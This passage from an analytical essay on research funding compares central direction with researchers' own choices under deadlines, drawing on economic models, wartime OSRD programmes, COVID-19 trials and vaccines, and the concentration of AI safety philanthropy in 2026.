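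The advantage of leaving the choice to researchers grows as time runs short. Suppose the best dose for an experiment lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the researcher knows it. If there is time for one yes-or-no answer, a planner can learn whether the dose is above or below 50 and choose the middle of that half, which will miss the best dose by 12.5 on average. With time for three answers the average error is about 3, and with ten it is almost zero, so a planner with enough time can set the dose nearly as well as the researcher.

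The apparent contradiction with Bolton and Farrell arises because the two papers are about different decisions. Bolton and Farrell ask which team should do a job that only one needs to do. Mookherjee and Tsumagari consider two agents whose work is necessary and ask who should decide the details. A research lead with six months left could reasonably follow both papers by quickly deciding which group will build a measuring instrument and then letting that group design it.

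The second result is harder to apply to research than to a factory. In the model, the principal can verify afterwards what each agent produced and what messages they sent, and can commit in advance to a payment rule. A funder can count a laboratory's papers but cannot easily measure how much they helped. Delegation under a deadline therefore depends more on shared aims, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Mookherjee and Tsumagari also assume that agents don't collude and that messages contain no errors.

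They also point out that central control can make the principal a bottleneck. If all messages have to pass through her, one agent must tell her something and wait for her to tell the other agent. If at least one agent can read and write as quickly as she can, the agents can share more information before the deadline by talking directly.

By contrast, Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, finds that central coordination is much faster. His simulated agents are numbered, stand in a line in random order and have to sort themselves from lowest to highest. In the centralized version, everyone reports their number to a coordinator, who puts them in order in a single step. In the decentralized version, randomly chosen neighbours compare numbers and swap places if they are out of order, and each simulation runs for 1,000 steps. The coordinator is faster mainly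 because Veetil assumed that one person can process every report at once.

His result about mistakes depends less on that assumption. When agents sometimes report a wrong number, the errors do more harm in the centralized system, because an agent sent to the wrong place also takes another agent's place. A mistake between neighbours affects only a small part of the line. Veetil therefore recommends centralization when a task is urgent and reports are reliable. Those two conditions may seldom occur together in research, since people are more likely to make mistakes when they have to report in a hurry.

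Polanyi would not have accepted urgency as a reason to abandon free choice. The helpers in his jigsaw puzzle had to finish it "in the shortest possible time", and he thought they would finish sooner without a supervisor. Mookherjee and Tsumagari's argument about direct communication supports this view.

But scientists learn of each other's results much later than the helpers in the puzzle do, and a deadline makes that delay more serious. If the deadline is eighteen months away and papers take two years to appear, researchers will reach it without having adjusted to one another. A funder could respond by assigning everyone a task, but could also pay for monthly meetings and rapid sharing of unpublished results, which would let researchers see some of each other's progress, as the helpers do. Polanyi's concession that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency is compatible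 with either response.

### Several paths at once

When nobody knows which approach will work, trying several at once can save time. Nelson (1959) analysed this strategy for the US Air Force in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He thought it was most clearly justified when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. RAND's summary adds that if time is important, a developer should run more projects in parallel and spend faster on each one.

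Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 article, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through its main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which would need another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it would need another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then develop the best.

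| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second reduces the risk of being left with a bad design. The best number of prototypes is three if a month's delay does $1 million of damage, and five if it does $5 million. Greater urgency therefore calls for more approaches, although people who feel pressed for time may be tempted to pick one and put everybody on it.

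Somebody has to pay for those approaches, including the ones researchers would rather avoid. Nelson's example doesn't have this problem because all the designs look equally good before the tests. Usually some look better than others, and too many of the researchers competing for credit choose those. Companies have a similar problem. According to *The road not taken*, an economic analysis of how competing firms choose research projects, governments should subsidize projects that have high development costs and high potential payoffs.

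The approach ranked highest is not always the one that works. Scherer reports that the rankings of five methods for making atomic-bomb material changed several times between 1940 and 1943. A funder who had kept only the top-ranked method in any one year would have relied on a ranking that soon changed.

However, central funding does not guarantee variety. Scherer points out that when a single organization runs several trials, they may all follow the technical approach it prefers. In the fighter example, if two prototypes use the same approach and succeed or fail together, the second adds $10 million and saves no time. A funder who wants different approaches may need to choose them deliberately or divide the money among people who disagree about what is promising.

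Parallel work also wastes money if an early trial would have shown that the later ones were unnecessary. Scherer compares Nelson's strategy with building one prototype at a time and stopping when one proves good. With at most three prototypes, building one at a time costs $80.4 million on average, about $10 million less than building all three at once, but it takes 65.7 months instead of 46.5. In separate calculations, Scherer found that splitting the trials over two rounds was much more profitable than running them all at once, and that a third or fourth round added little. A funder who has time to pause even once and learn from the first results may therefore get most of the benefit of running trials in sequence.

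### Less time to explore

Parallel paths help a funder choose among approaches that people have already identified. Exploration means trying something uncertain to learn whether it is worth pursuing. A deadline limits its value because researchers need time to use what they learn. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses*, a psychological study, states the general principle that it is often better to start by exploring when many choices lie ahead.

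Suppose a laboratory has a reliable method that produces one useful result a year. A new method has a 20 per cent chance of producing two results a year and an 80 per cent chance of producing none, and one year of work would show which. In that year the laboratory can expect 0.6 of a result less than the reliable method would produce. In every later year it can expect 0.2 of a result more, because it keeps the new method if it works and returns to the old one if it doesn't. The trial therefore makes up for the first year's loss by the end of the fourth year. Over ten years the laboratory can expect 11.2 results instead of 10, but over two years only 1.6 instead of 2.

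People seem to roughly follow this logic. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, had volunteers choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards, with one free choice in some games and six in others. Volunteers with six choices left were more likely to try the option they knew less about, and their choices were more random. The rewards were small and the games lasted only a few choices, so the results are weak evidence of how well scientists judge a horizon of several years.

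Researchers may also face personal deadlines shorter than the field's, for example when they need a permanent job. A funder can then increase exploration by offering longer contracts, without having to choose the topics. When the field's own deadline is two years away, the researcher's caution is appropriate and a funder has less to correct.

The 60-person example gives a similar result. If researchers have half as much time, each one's chance of finding the answer is about half as large. Credit-seekers then all choose method A, and the field's chance of success is 0.544. The ideal planner puts 47 people on A and 13 on B, which raises the chance to 0.567. Planning now adds about two percentage points, compared with five when there was more time. With a quarter of the original time, the planner also puts everyone on A, so planning adds nothing.

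This seems to conflict with Nelson's advice to pursue more paths when time is short. But Nelson's Air Force can buy more prototypes, while the field in the example has a fixed number of researchers, so dividing them among methods leaves each method with too little effort to finish in time. If a funder can pay for more people, there is again a reason to pursue a second method. In the example, 120 researchers working for half the time do as well as 60 working for the full time, and the planner would again gain about five points over credit-seekers. In real projects, extra people make up for lost time less well, because some steps have to follow one another and new researchers need training.

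A deadline also makes moving people less worthwhile, because it may arrive before they recover from the pivot penalty. A funder in a hurry will usually gain more by paying people who already know a neglected method to continue with it than by persuading others to take it up.

### Mistaken deadlines

The case for direction is strongest when few teams can do the work, they differ little in cost or ability, the person in charge can decide immediately, and the result loses value quickly if it is late. If any of these conditions is missing, urgency alone is weak support for central control. For example, an urgent problem may depend on skills that only the researchers themselves know about, and a planner who assigns it at random will often choose badly.

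The planner may also be wrong about the deadline. In the two-team example, a planner who takes charge because each period of delay seems to halve the value of the result achieves 0.400 instead of 0.438 if delay does not reduce the value. Leaving the teams alone when delay does halve the value achieves 0.382 instead of 0.400. Both losses are small because even the wrong arrangement gets the work done.

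Mistakes about parallel work cost a little more. A funder who builds three prototypes at once instead of one at a time spends an extra $10.4 million to save 19 months. This is worth doing if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000. If delay costs nothing but the funder believes it costs $1 million a month, the whole $10.4 million is wasted. If delay does cost $1 million a month and the funder ignores this and builds one prototype at a time, the loss is about $8.8 million.

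A laboratory can decide whether to explore without knowing the deadline. Suppose the laboratory with the reliable method has either two or ten years left, after which results will be worthless. Trying the new method loses 0.4 of a result if the deadline is in two years and gains 1.2 if it is in ten. The laboratory should therefore explore unless it thinks the chance of the early deadline is above 75 per cent. If results are three times as valuable when the deadline is early, because more is at stake, the threshold falls to 50 per cent, so a small chance of an early deadline is still a poor reason to stop exploring.

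Repeated false deadlines do more damage. If the laboratory always believes it has two years left, it never tries the new method. After ten years it has produced 10 results when it could have expected 11.2, and it still does not know whether the new method works. Each decision looked sensible at the time, so no single review would reveal the mistake.

The people who announce a deadline may benefit from it. A research lead can more easily gain control, and a funder can more easily win support for a favourite programme, by persuading others that time is short. Researchers outside the decision often cannot check the claim. But they can ask what evidence would make the lead postpone the deadline, and on what date they will be free to choose their own problems again if nothing has happened by then.

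## What do wartime and pandemic research show?

During the Second World War, American scientists had little reason to doubt that time was short, and most expected to return to their own research when the fighting ended. Their work for the government is therefore a good test of central direction under a real deadline. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee to organize military research. A year later Roosevelt expanded the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which placed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) reconstruct how the agency worked, partly from the accounts of people who had run it. They warn that some of those people had policies to promote.

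### How the agency directed scientists

Ideas for weapons research came from the agency's own scientists, the armed forces and Allied governments. A section of specialists turned each idea into a plan with a budget and a list of possible contractors, a committee voted on it at a weekly meeting, and Bush made the final decision. He later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes had begun in the sections, where specialists met officers who knew the problems in the field. The agency's medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research, worked more like a modern grant agency. Laboratories sent it proposals, panels of leading medical researchers graded them, and the committee usually followed the grades. When nobody proposed work on a problem the committee cared about, its members asked suitable researchers to take it on.

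Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the current war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he expected such rockets to matter only in a later war. To save time, the agency surveyed universities' staff and equipment and preferred institutions that needed few new people. This avoided much of the pivot penalty but concentrated the money. Ten universities received more than 60 per cent of it, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone received 23 per cent.

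Each OSRD contract named a problem and a date for the final report, and deliberately left the method open. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and the agency extended them if the work was going well. It could review a project within a week, and contractors usually started work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The OSRD thus decided centrally who would work on what and let the researchers decide how, which is roughly what the models of urgency recommend.

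By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the agency's research had involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists. Few would have picked these problems in peacetime, but most seem to have willingly set aside their own research because they shared the agency's goal. Refusing could be risky for some, since a young scientist who left a contractor's laboratory might lose his draft exemption. Companies bargained harder, and several refused contracts that let the government decide who would own their inventions. The agency gave way and offered contractors the first right to patent what they invented.

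### Rival routes to one result

The agency often paid for several approaches when nobody knew which would work. In May 1942 it was supporting five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, three that separated a rare form of uranium and two that made plutonium. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before they knew whether any would work on a large scale. A year later they had abandoned one method and were about to abandon another, and the Army took over the work as part of the Manhattan Project. Studying five methods in the laboratory cost little compared with building the factories. The OSRD's fission research cost $19 million, while the whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion.

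One of the abandoned methods, the centrifuge, later became the standard way to enrich uranium. Dropping it may still have been right in 1943, when the engineering was harder and the bomb was urgent. In 1944 the Army also adopted thermal diffusion, a method from outside the five, to speed up the others. It was available because the Navy had paid for its development separately.

The Committee on Medical Research thought chemists were more likely to supply penicillin by synthesizing it than drug companies were by growing mould, but it supported both. The chemists did not succeed during the war, while the companies increased their output to nearly 650 billion units in June 1945, enough to treat about 650,000 patients. The work on synthesis may also have slowed production by fermentation. Some companies reportedly hesitated to build fermentation plants because a successful synthesis would have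 made them worthless.

The search for a malaria drug was broader still. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Their most valuable find, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Atabrine protected the troops instead. It had been on sale in the United States before the war, but soldiers were reluctant to take it because of its unpleasant side effects. After research showed that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur in effect ordered his men to use it.

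Radar needed less hedging because the basic physics was familiar. In 1940 British scientists brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that generated powerful short radio waves. The agency concentrated the work in one laboratory at MIT, which grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff and improved its designs step by step. The agency rejected a suggestion to divide the laboratory among several universities because it thought the work would suffer.

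### What lasted after the war

The effects of wartime direction lasted much longer than the four to five years that Myers found for NIH requests. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) compared county-technology pairs that received different amounts of OSRD research. These pairs had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 those with the most wartime research were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than those with none. American invention as a whole shifted permanently towards electronics and communications.

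The US wartime medical research effort cost about $400 million in 2024 dollars and followed a similar pattern. According to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), supported subjects with few prewar publications had roughly doubled their output relative to unsupported subjects by the early 1950s, and were still about 60 per cent ahead in 1970. Well-established subjects that received support gained about 40 per cent at their wartime peak but had returned to roughly their 1940 level by 1970. Direction had its most lasting effect where little research existed before, much as Weaver's did in biology.

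Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, attribute the long-term effect to what the programmes left behind, such as new drugs, instruments, manufacturing methods and partnerships that researchers continued to use. The subjects also gained a new funder when the medical committee closed and the US Public Health Service took over about forty of its contracts, which became the start of the NIH's grants to outside researchers. Scientists who had changed subject could therefore get further funding for their new one, which Myers's applicants often could not.

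These comparisons probably overstate the effect of central direction. The agency chose subjects that looked ready to grow, and penicillin would have attracted researchers after the war anyway. Some of the growth in supported subjects may also have come from researchers who left unsupported ones. Support did not always last. Research on antimalarial drugs rose sharply during the war and then fell back.

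### Small trials and one large one

In early 2020, doctors wanted to know which existing drugs would help patients with COVID-19. Thousands of researchers started trials, mostly without coordinating them. More than 400 registered studies included hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that had attracted early publicity.

Most of these trials were too small to answer the question. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, which covered trials registered by 3 April 2020, found that even randomized trials typically planned to enrol only 134 patients in each group. If 20 per cent of patients would die without the drug, a trial needs about 906 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the drug cuts deaths by a quarter.

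Janet Woodcock, who led the US government's work on COVID-19 treatments, expected only about 6 per cent of study arms to produce usable evidence, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. In 2021 she and her colleague Kevin Bugin reported that about 5 per cent of arms were both randomized and large enough to be informative. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials* used different criteria and found that only 29.9 per cent of early trials on the American registry met its standards for design, feasibility and avoiding duplication of other work.

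Two Oxford professors, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, designed Britain's RECOVERY trial, which began recruiting in March 2020. The government's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol patients in it and other national trials, and within three months more than 11,000 had joined RECOVERY. In *RECOVERY trial*, Landray argued that a single spectacular cure was unlikely and that moderate benefits would still be important, so the trial had to be large.

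The trial randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and 4,321 to usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the dexamethasone group and 25.7 per cent of the usual-care group had died. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 per cent. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit. The trial found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine or from lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment.

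No doctor could have discovered dexamethasone's overall effect from experience. Among 100 patients given the drug, about 23 would have died instead of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial with 134 patients per arm would have detected it only about 8 per cent of the time. About 27 such trials combined would have had enough patients, but only if they tested the same drug in similar patients and measured the same outcome. Researchers working independently seldom agreed on these things. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* criticizes them for neglecting plain outcomes such as death and length of hospital stay, and for using different definitions of the disease.

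Competition for credit helps to explain the small trials. A doctor who runs her own trial can lead the resulting paper, but one who enrols fifty patients in RECOVERY becomes one of thousands of contributors. In the earlier examples of crowding, competition for credit led too many researchers to work on one method. Here it also split patients into groups too small to learn from, even when the trials tested the same drug.

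Doctors in the RECOVERY trial gave up much less discretion than the word "central" suggests. They could use what they knew about a patient to keep that patient out of a treatment arm if they thought the drug was unsuitable. The government backed a proposal from academics, rather than designing the study or setting its leaders' agenda itself, and then steered patients and research nurses towards the trial.

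Central design did not guarantee success. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* examined 16 COVID-19 trials that tested several treatments under a common plan, and concluded that only RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP had fulfilled their promise. RECOVERY had advantages that others lacked, including a national health service with research staff already in its hospitals. Oxford's own account, REF 2021's *RECOVERY Trial*, also credits the university's experience with epidemic diseases, including trials it ran in Wuhan earlier in the outbreak.

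### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get a COVID-19 vaccine quickly. It supported six candidates, two of each of three types. One type uses messenger RNA (mRNA) to make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, another uses a different virus to deliver the instructions for making that piece, and the third injects a protein made in a factory.

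Working on several types of vaccine reduces the risk that every company fails for the same reason. Suppose each type has a 50 per cent chance of working against the new virus and, if it does, each company has a 60 per cent chance of making a successful vaccine. Six companies working on the same type would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing at least one successful vaccine. Two companies on each of three types would have about an 80 per cent chance, provided that the types fail independently.

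The government also ordered doses before regulators had approved them. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses and would pay only if the vaccine was authorized and delivered. This worked like a prize, and Pfizer paid for its own development. Moderna and others also received money for trials and factories so that they could make doses while the trials were still running. If one of their vaccines had failed, the government would have paid for doses that nobody could use.

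Regulators authorized both mRNA vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Two of the other four won American authorization, one in February 2021 and the other in July 2022. A planner with perfect foresight would have backed only the mRNA vaccines, but in May 2020 no company had yet brought one to market.

Gross and Sampat think the government's response was too narrow, because doctors also needed better treatments, tests and ways to manage crowded hospitals. They argue that a single agency like the OSRD might have coordinated research on all of these. This is plausible but untested, and an agency with that much to oversee might have given the vaccines less attention.

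### What the leaders already knew

In most of these cases, leaders chose among routes that scientists had already opened, and could measure whether a route worked.

| Programme | What existed at the start | How leaders could check progress |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Radio physics, then the British magnetron | Whether a set detected aircraft |
| Bomb material | The discovery of nuclear fission | How much usable material a method produced |
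| Penicillin | A purified drug from Oxford | Units produced and patients cured |
| Malaria | Quinine and atabrine | Cases of malaria among soldiers |
| RECOVERY | Mostly drugs already in use for other diseases | Deaths within 28 days |
| Warp Speed | Vaccine types already in development | Illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers |

James Conant, one of the OSRD's leaders, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. Much of the basic research done before the war had no military or commercial purpose. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938 while trying to identify the substances that formed when they bombarded uranium with neutrons. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in a contaminated dish of bacteria. Neither project would have been an obvious choice for a planner in 1935 who wanted a bomb or an antibiotic.

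The research behind mRNA vaccines is harder to classify. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted Katalin Karikó, a biochemist whose grant applications for mRNA research kept failing. Ten years later she and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed that changing one of mRNA's chemical building blocks weakens the immune system's reaction to it. Both mRNA vaccines authorized in December 2020 use a modification of this kind. Karikó chose her own problem, which supports Polanyi's view, but her peers thought little of it, so she succeeded in spite of the competition for credit. Central direction also contributed before the pandemic, when DARPA began funding Moderna's mRNA work in 2013.

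These discoveries, like the best-known directed programmes, are famous because they succeeded. Directed work can also lead to basic discoveries. Gross and Sampat found that wartime medical contracts, which had practical aims, led to substantial growth in basic science. In the programme on blood substitutes, for example, researchers learned to separate blood into its components, which gave them new ways to study it.

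### Goals that are hard to check

Some of the OSRD's methods would work just as well in a field where success is hard to measure. A funder there can survey who is able to do what, state a problem and leave the method open, and let people start before the paperwork is complete. It can also pay for several rival approaches, but it would have more trouble deciding which ones to stop. The bomb's planners could drop the centrifuge because it lagged behind the other methods. The penicillin committee preferred synthesis, and would probably have kept funding the chemists if production figures had not shown that this preference was wrong.

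In Nelson's fighter aircraft example, if tests cannot show which of three prototypes is best, the Air Force has to choose one at random. The average cost then rises from $90.8 million to $110 million, and the average time from 46.5 months to 58. The Air Force would do better to build only one prototype. A funder who cannot compare rival approaches may still want to support several, in case better evidence arrives later, but should not expect parallel work to save time by itself.

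Buying results in advance also requires a clear test of success. Warp Speed could pay Pfizer on delivery because an independent regulator would decide whether the vaccine worked. In a field without one, a buyer would have to rely on the seller's own evidence or on a measure the seller could meet without solving the problem.

RECOVERY is the most useful example for such a field because it gave doctors a test of drugs when they had many opinions but almost no reliable way to choose between them. Its organizers decided how everyone would measure success, and doctors then changed their practice in response to the results, without anyone having to order them to. Individual researchers have little reason to build a shared test because most of the benefit goes to others, so a central funder can help build one even if it knows less than they do about the treatments.

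Everyone in the RECOVERY trial already agreed that fewer deaths meant success, whereas neuroscientists did not agree on what would count as a successful simulation of the brain, so a common test would have favoured whichever side designed it. If a field disagrees about what success means, a funder could pay rival groups to develop different tests and compare the results. This would be slower than one large trial, and the funder would still have to decide what to do when the tests gave different answers.

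## When should a large alignment funder override researchers' choices?

Alignment research has no agreed test of success, and one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, now supplies more than half of the money donors give to it. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people and setting up organizations for them to work in. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

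### Who pays

The table gives rough public estimates of what the main philanthropic funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | Makes grants through its own staff, who often approach people first |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | Mostly advises wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Gives away money as a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
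| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | Makes grants on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Combines the judgements of several recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $20 million | Uses the same method in quicker rounds |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Mainly supports academic research |
| Manifund | $6 million | Lets independent "regrantors" choose |
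| BlueDot Impact | $4 million | Makes fast, small grants to newcomers |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provides 56 per cent of about $1.78 billion. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares. It runs from near zero for many small funders to 10,000 for a single one. Here it is about 3,800, roughly what two or three equal funders would produce. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

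By similar estimates, funding was more concentrated in 2025, when Coefficient Giving accounted for almost three quarters of the total and the index was near 5,700. Coefficient Giving's budget has more than doubled since then, but Longview's has grown almost sixfold and the OpenAI Foundation started from nothing.

These numbers are rough. Longview's figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and counting all the donors it advises as one funder makes the field look more concentrated than it is. Some dollars are counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Two small funds are left out because we have no reliable estimate for them. The table also leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams, so the index understates the choice available to a researcher willing to work for either.

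Coefficient Giving wrote, under its old name, that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. Each dollar they raise elsewhere then allows Coefficient Giving to give them about one more. But the funder provides 56 per cent of the total, and its share would be below half if every grantee got less than half its income from it. Unless governments or companies make up the difference, some groups must depend on Coefficient Giving for most of what they spend.

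Large organizations have the fewest alternative funders. In 2025 Manifund made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, while Coefficient Giving published 226 grants totaling about $400 million. Somebody who needs $25,000 for six months of work can try several funders, but an organization that needs $100 million has perhaps three to ask.

### How the funders steer

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million over five months through a request for proposals, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), that listed 21 research areas. The funder marked eight of them as favourites, including ways of constraining models that may be working against their developers. It set a high bar for three others and advised applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. It welcomed proposals outside the list but gave them lower priority. Open Philanthropy acknowledged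 that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim to rank topics objectively.

One of the three discouraged areas was new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that hopes to develop theoretical reasons for trusting such systems. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The two decisions are compatible, because the earlier advice set a high bar for moonshots but didn't rule them out, and Resolution works partly on established ideas. But a theorist who took the advice in 2025 and switched to a favoured topic may now regret it.

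Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is almost as large as its total commitments to the field in 2024. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution will get $108 million in any case and the other $52 million if its hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. Neither condition depends on which topics it researches. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leads the organization and plans to let a handful of research directors run their own areas. The funder has therefore chosen a leader and a general approach and left the choice of problems to him and his colleagues, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with its investigators, though on a far larger scale.

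Coefficient Giving also looks for people to start organizations that it thinks should exist. Its public call for founders, Project Tailwind, opened in September 2026 with talent scouts and a bounty for referrals. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it offers anything from $200,000 to develop an idea to more than $200 million to expand an established group. It lists initiatives but tells applicants, "if you have a better idea, pitch it to us". Software discards submissions that do not concern catastrophic risks from AI. The funder therefore insists on the purpose but is flexible about the method.

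At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Requiring fewer approvals helps unusual ideas get funded. If each staff member would independently back a strange but good proposal half the time, it passes one time in four when two people have to agree and one time in 32 when five do. But fewer approvals also let more bad ideas through, and a funder has to be able to tolerate that.

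UK AISI's Alignment Project relies more on peer review. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change, the account of how a project would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals.

About a fifth of the project's £27 million comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". This is easy to believe for the first round, because OpenAI described its money as paying for projects that reviewers had already vetted, and Business Today dates the statement to 19 February 2026, one day before the British government announced the winners. Later rounds are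 a better test, because by then the organizers know who their backers are and may want them to give again.

OpenAI chooses different topics when it runs a programme itself. Its own fellowship's priorities include safety evaluation, overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse (OpenAI, 2026), which are close to the needs of a company that sells AI. The Alignment Project's grants extend to computational complexity, economic theory and cognitive science. This suggests that a company's money supports a wider range of work when somebody else distributes it.

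Two smaller funders divide the decision among several people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, uses the S-process. Each recommender estimates how valuable the first dollars given to an applicant would be and how quickly further dollars would lose value, so recommenders have to think about marginal returns, as Kitcher's planner does. Software then divides the money. It tends to favour applicants whom at least one recommender rates very highly, so an applicant doesn't need everyone's approval. Manifund goes further by giving each of its regrantors a budget and publishing the grants they make. Together these two funders expect to give about 2 per cent of the money in the table.

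### The case for stepping in

Coefficient Giving's main argument is that important work goes undone. Its *About Project Tailwind* says there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators. When the funder thinks an organization should exist and doesn't, Coefficient Giving writes, "we consider it part of our jobs to help create it".

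Specialists leave some gaps alone, like the ones Myers heard about at the NIH, because they doubt the topic. Other gaps exist because filling them earns little credit, even when many researchers would be glad to have the result, such as a register of AI accidents or security software that every laboratory could use. The objection about private information has little force for this second kind of gap, because researchers don't avoid the work out of doubt about its value.

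Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress and builds tests of what models can do, fits this second kind. The grant is worth $68 million over three years, more than twice what Epoch received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four. Like RECOVERY's shared trial, Epoch's work helps people with rival opinions. A funder who is unsure whether a gap is an oversight or a warning can privately ask the specialists whether they would use the result if someone else produced it.

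The second argument is crowding. Resolution's founders think safety research inside AI companies has converged on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. OpenAI partly agrees, since it wants outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods stop working. Resolution's founders were raising money for the alternative when they wrote, so a count of researchers by agenda would be better evidence than their opinion, and funders are best placed to make one.

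A large funder does know more than researchers about how many people are about to start on a problem. Hayek's man on the spot lacks this information. UK AISI read hundreds of proposals that nobody else will see, so it learned what people wanted to do as well as what they did. Coefficient Giving sees its grantees' plans long before they publish. A funder could publish the number of people planning to work on each problem without steering anyone. That would help researchers who crowd into a problem by accident, though not the credit-seekers in the 60-person example.

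The third argument is urgency. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking expects transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), perhaps within a few years, and thinks that people who have long taken this possibility seriously are "looking increasingly correct". In a summary of advice from the broadcaster Rob Wiblin, the career advice group 80,000 Hours (2026) told staff at AI companies to check whether their project was the best use of their time and added, "If it's not, move immediately."

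Urgency supports much of what Coefficient Giving has changed. It approved a first $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and it settled Resolution's grant in six weeks. Few research funders could move that quickly, so it meets the speed condition in Bolton and Farrell's model. Few groups could have built an organization of Resolution's size, which also favours central choice. The funder also argues that organizations need time to hire, so money now is worth more than money in two years. That is a good reason to give early, but it doesn't justify choosing the topic.

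A funder who is wrong about the deadline loses little as long as it keeps hedging. Suppose the 60 researchers have either the full time or half of it. If the ideal planner prepares for the short deadline but has the full time, the chance of success falls from 0.795 to 0.777. The opposite mistake lowers it from 0.567 to 0.556. A planner who responds to the short deadline by putting everyone on A has only a 0.665 chance if the full time turns out to be available. Coefficient Giving has a team, under Claire Zabel, that plans for AI arriving within a few years, while its other teams spread their grants over different possibilities. This is sensible as long as the short-deadline team doesn't end up deciding for the others.

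### The case against

Grant applications are a poor way to find out what researchers think. A researcher who reads a funder's list of eight favourite topics will describe her project as one of them if she can. Helping an applicant improve his theory of change has a similar but milder effect, because he learns which theory the reviewers find convincing. His plan may get better, but the funder loses evidence about what researchers think. If sixty applicants all explain clearly how their work will make advanced AI safer, they seem to agree, but some of that agreement came from the funder's own staff.

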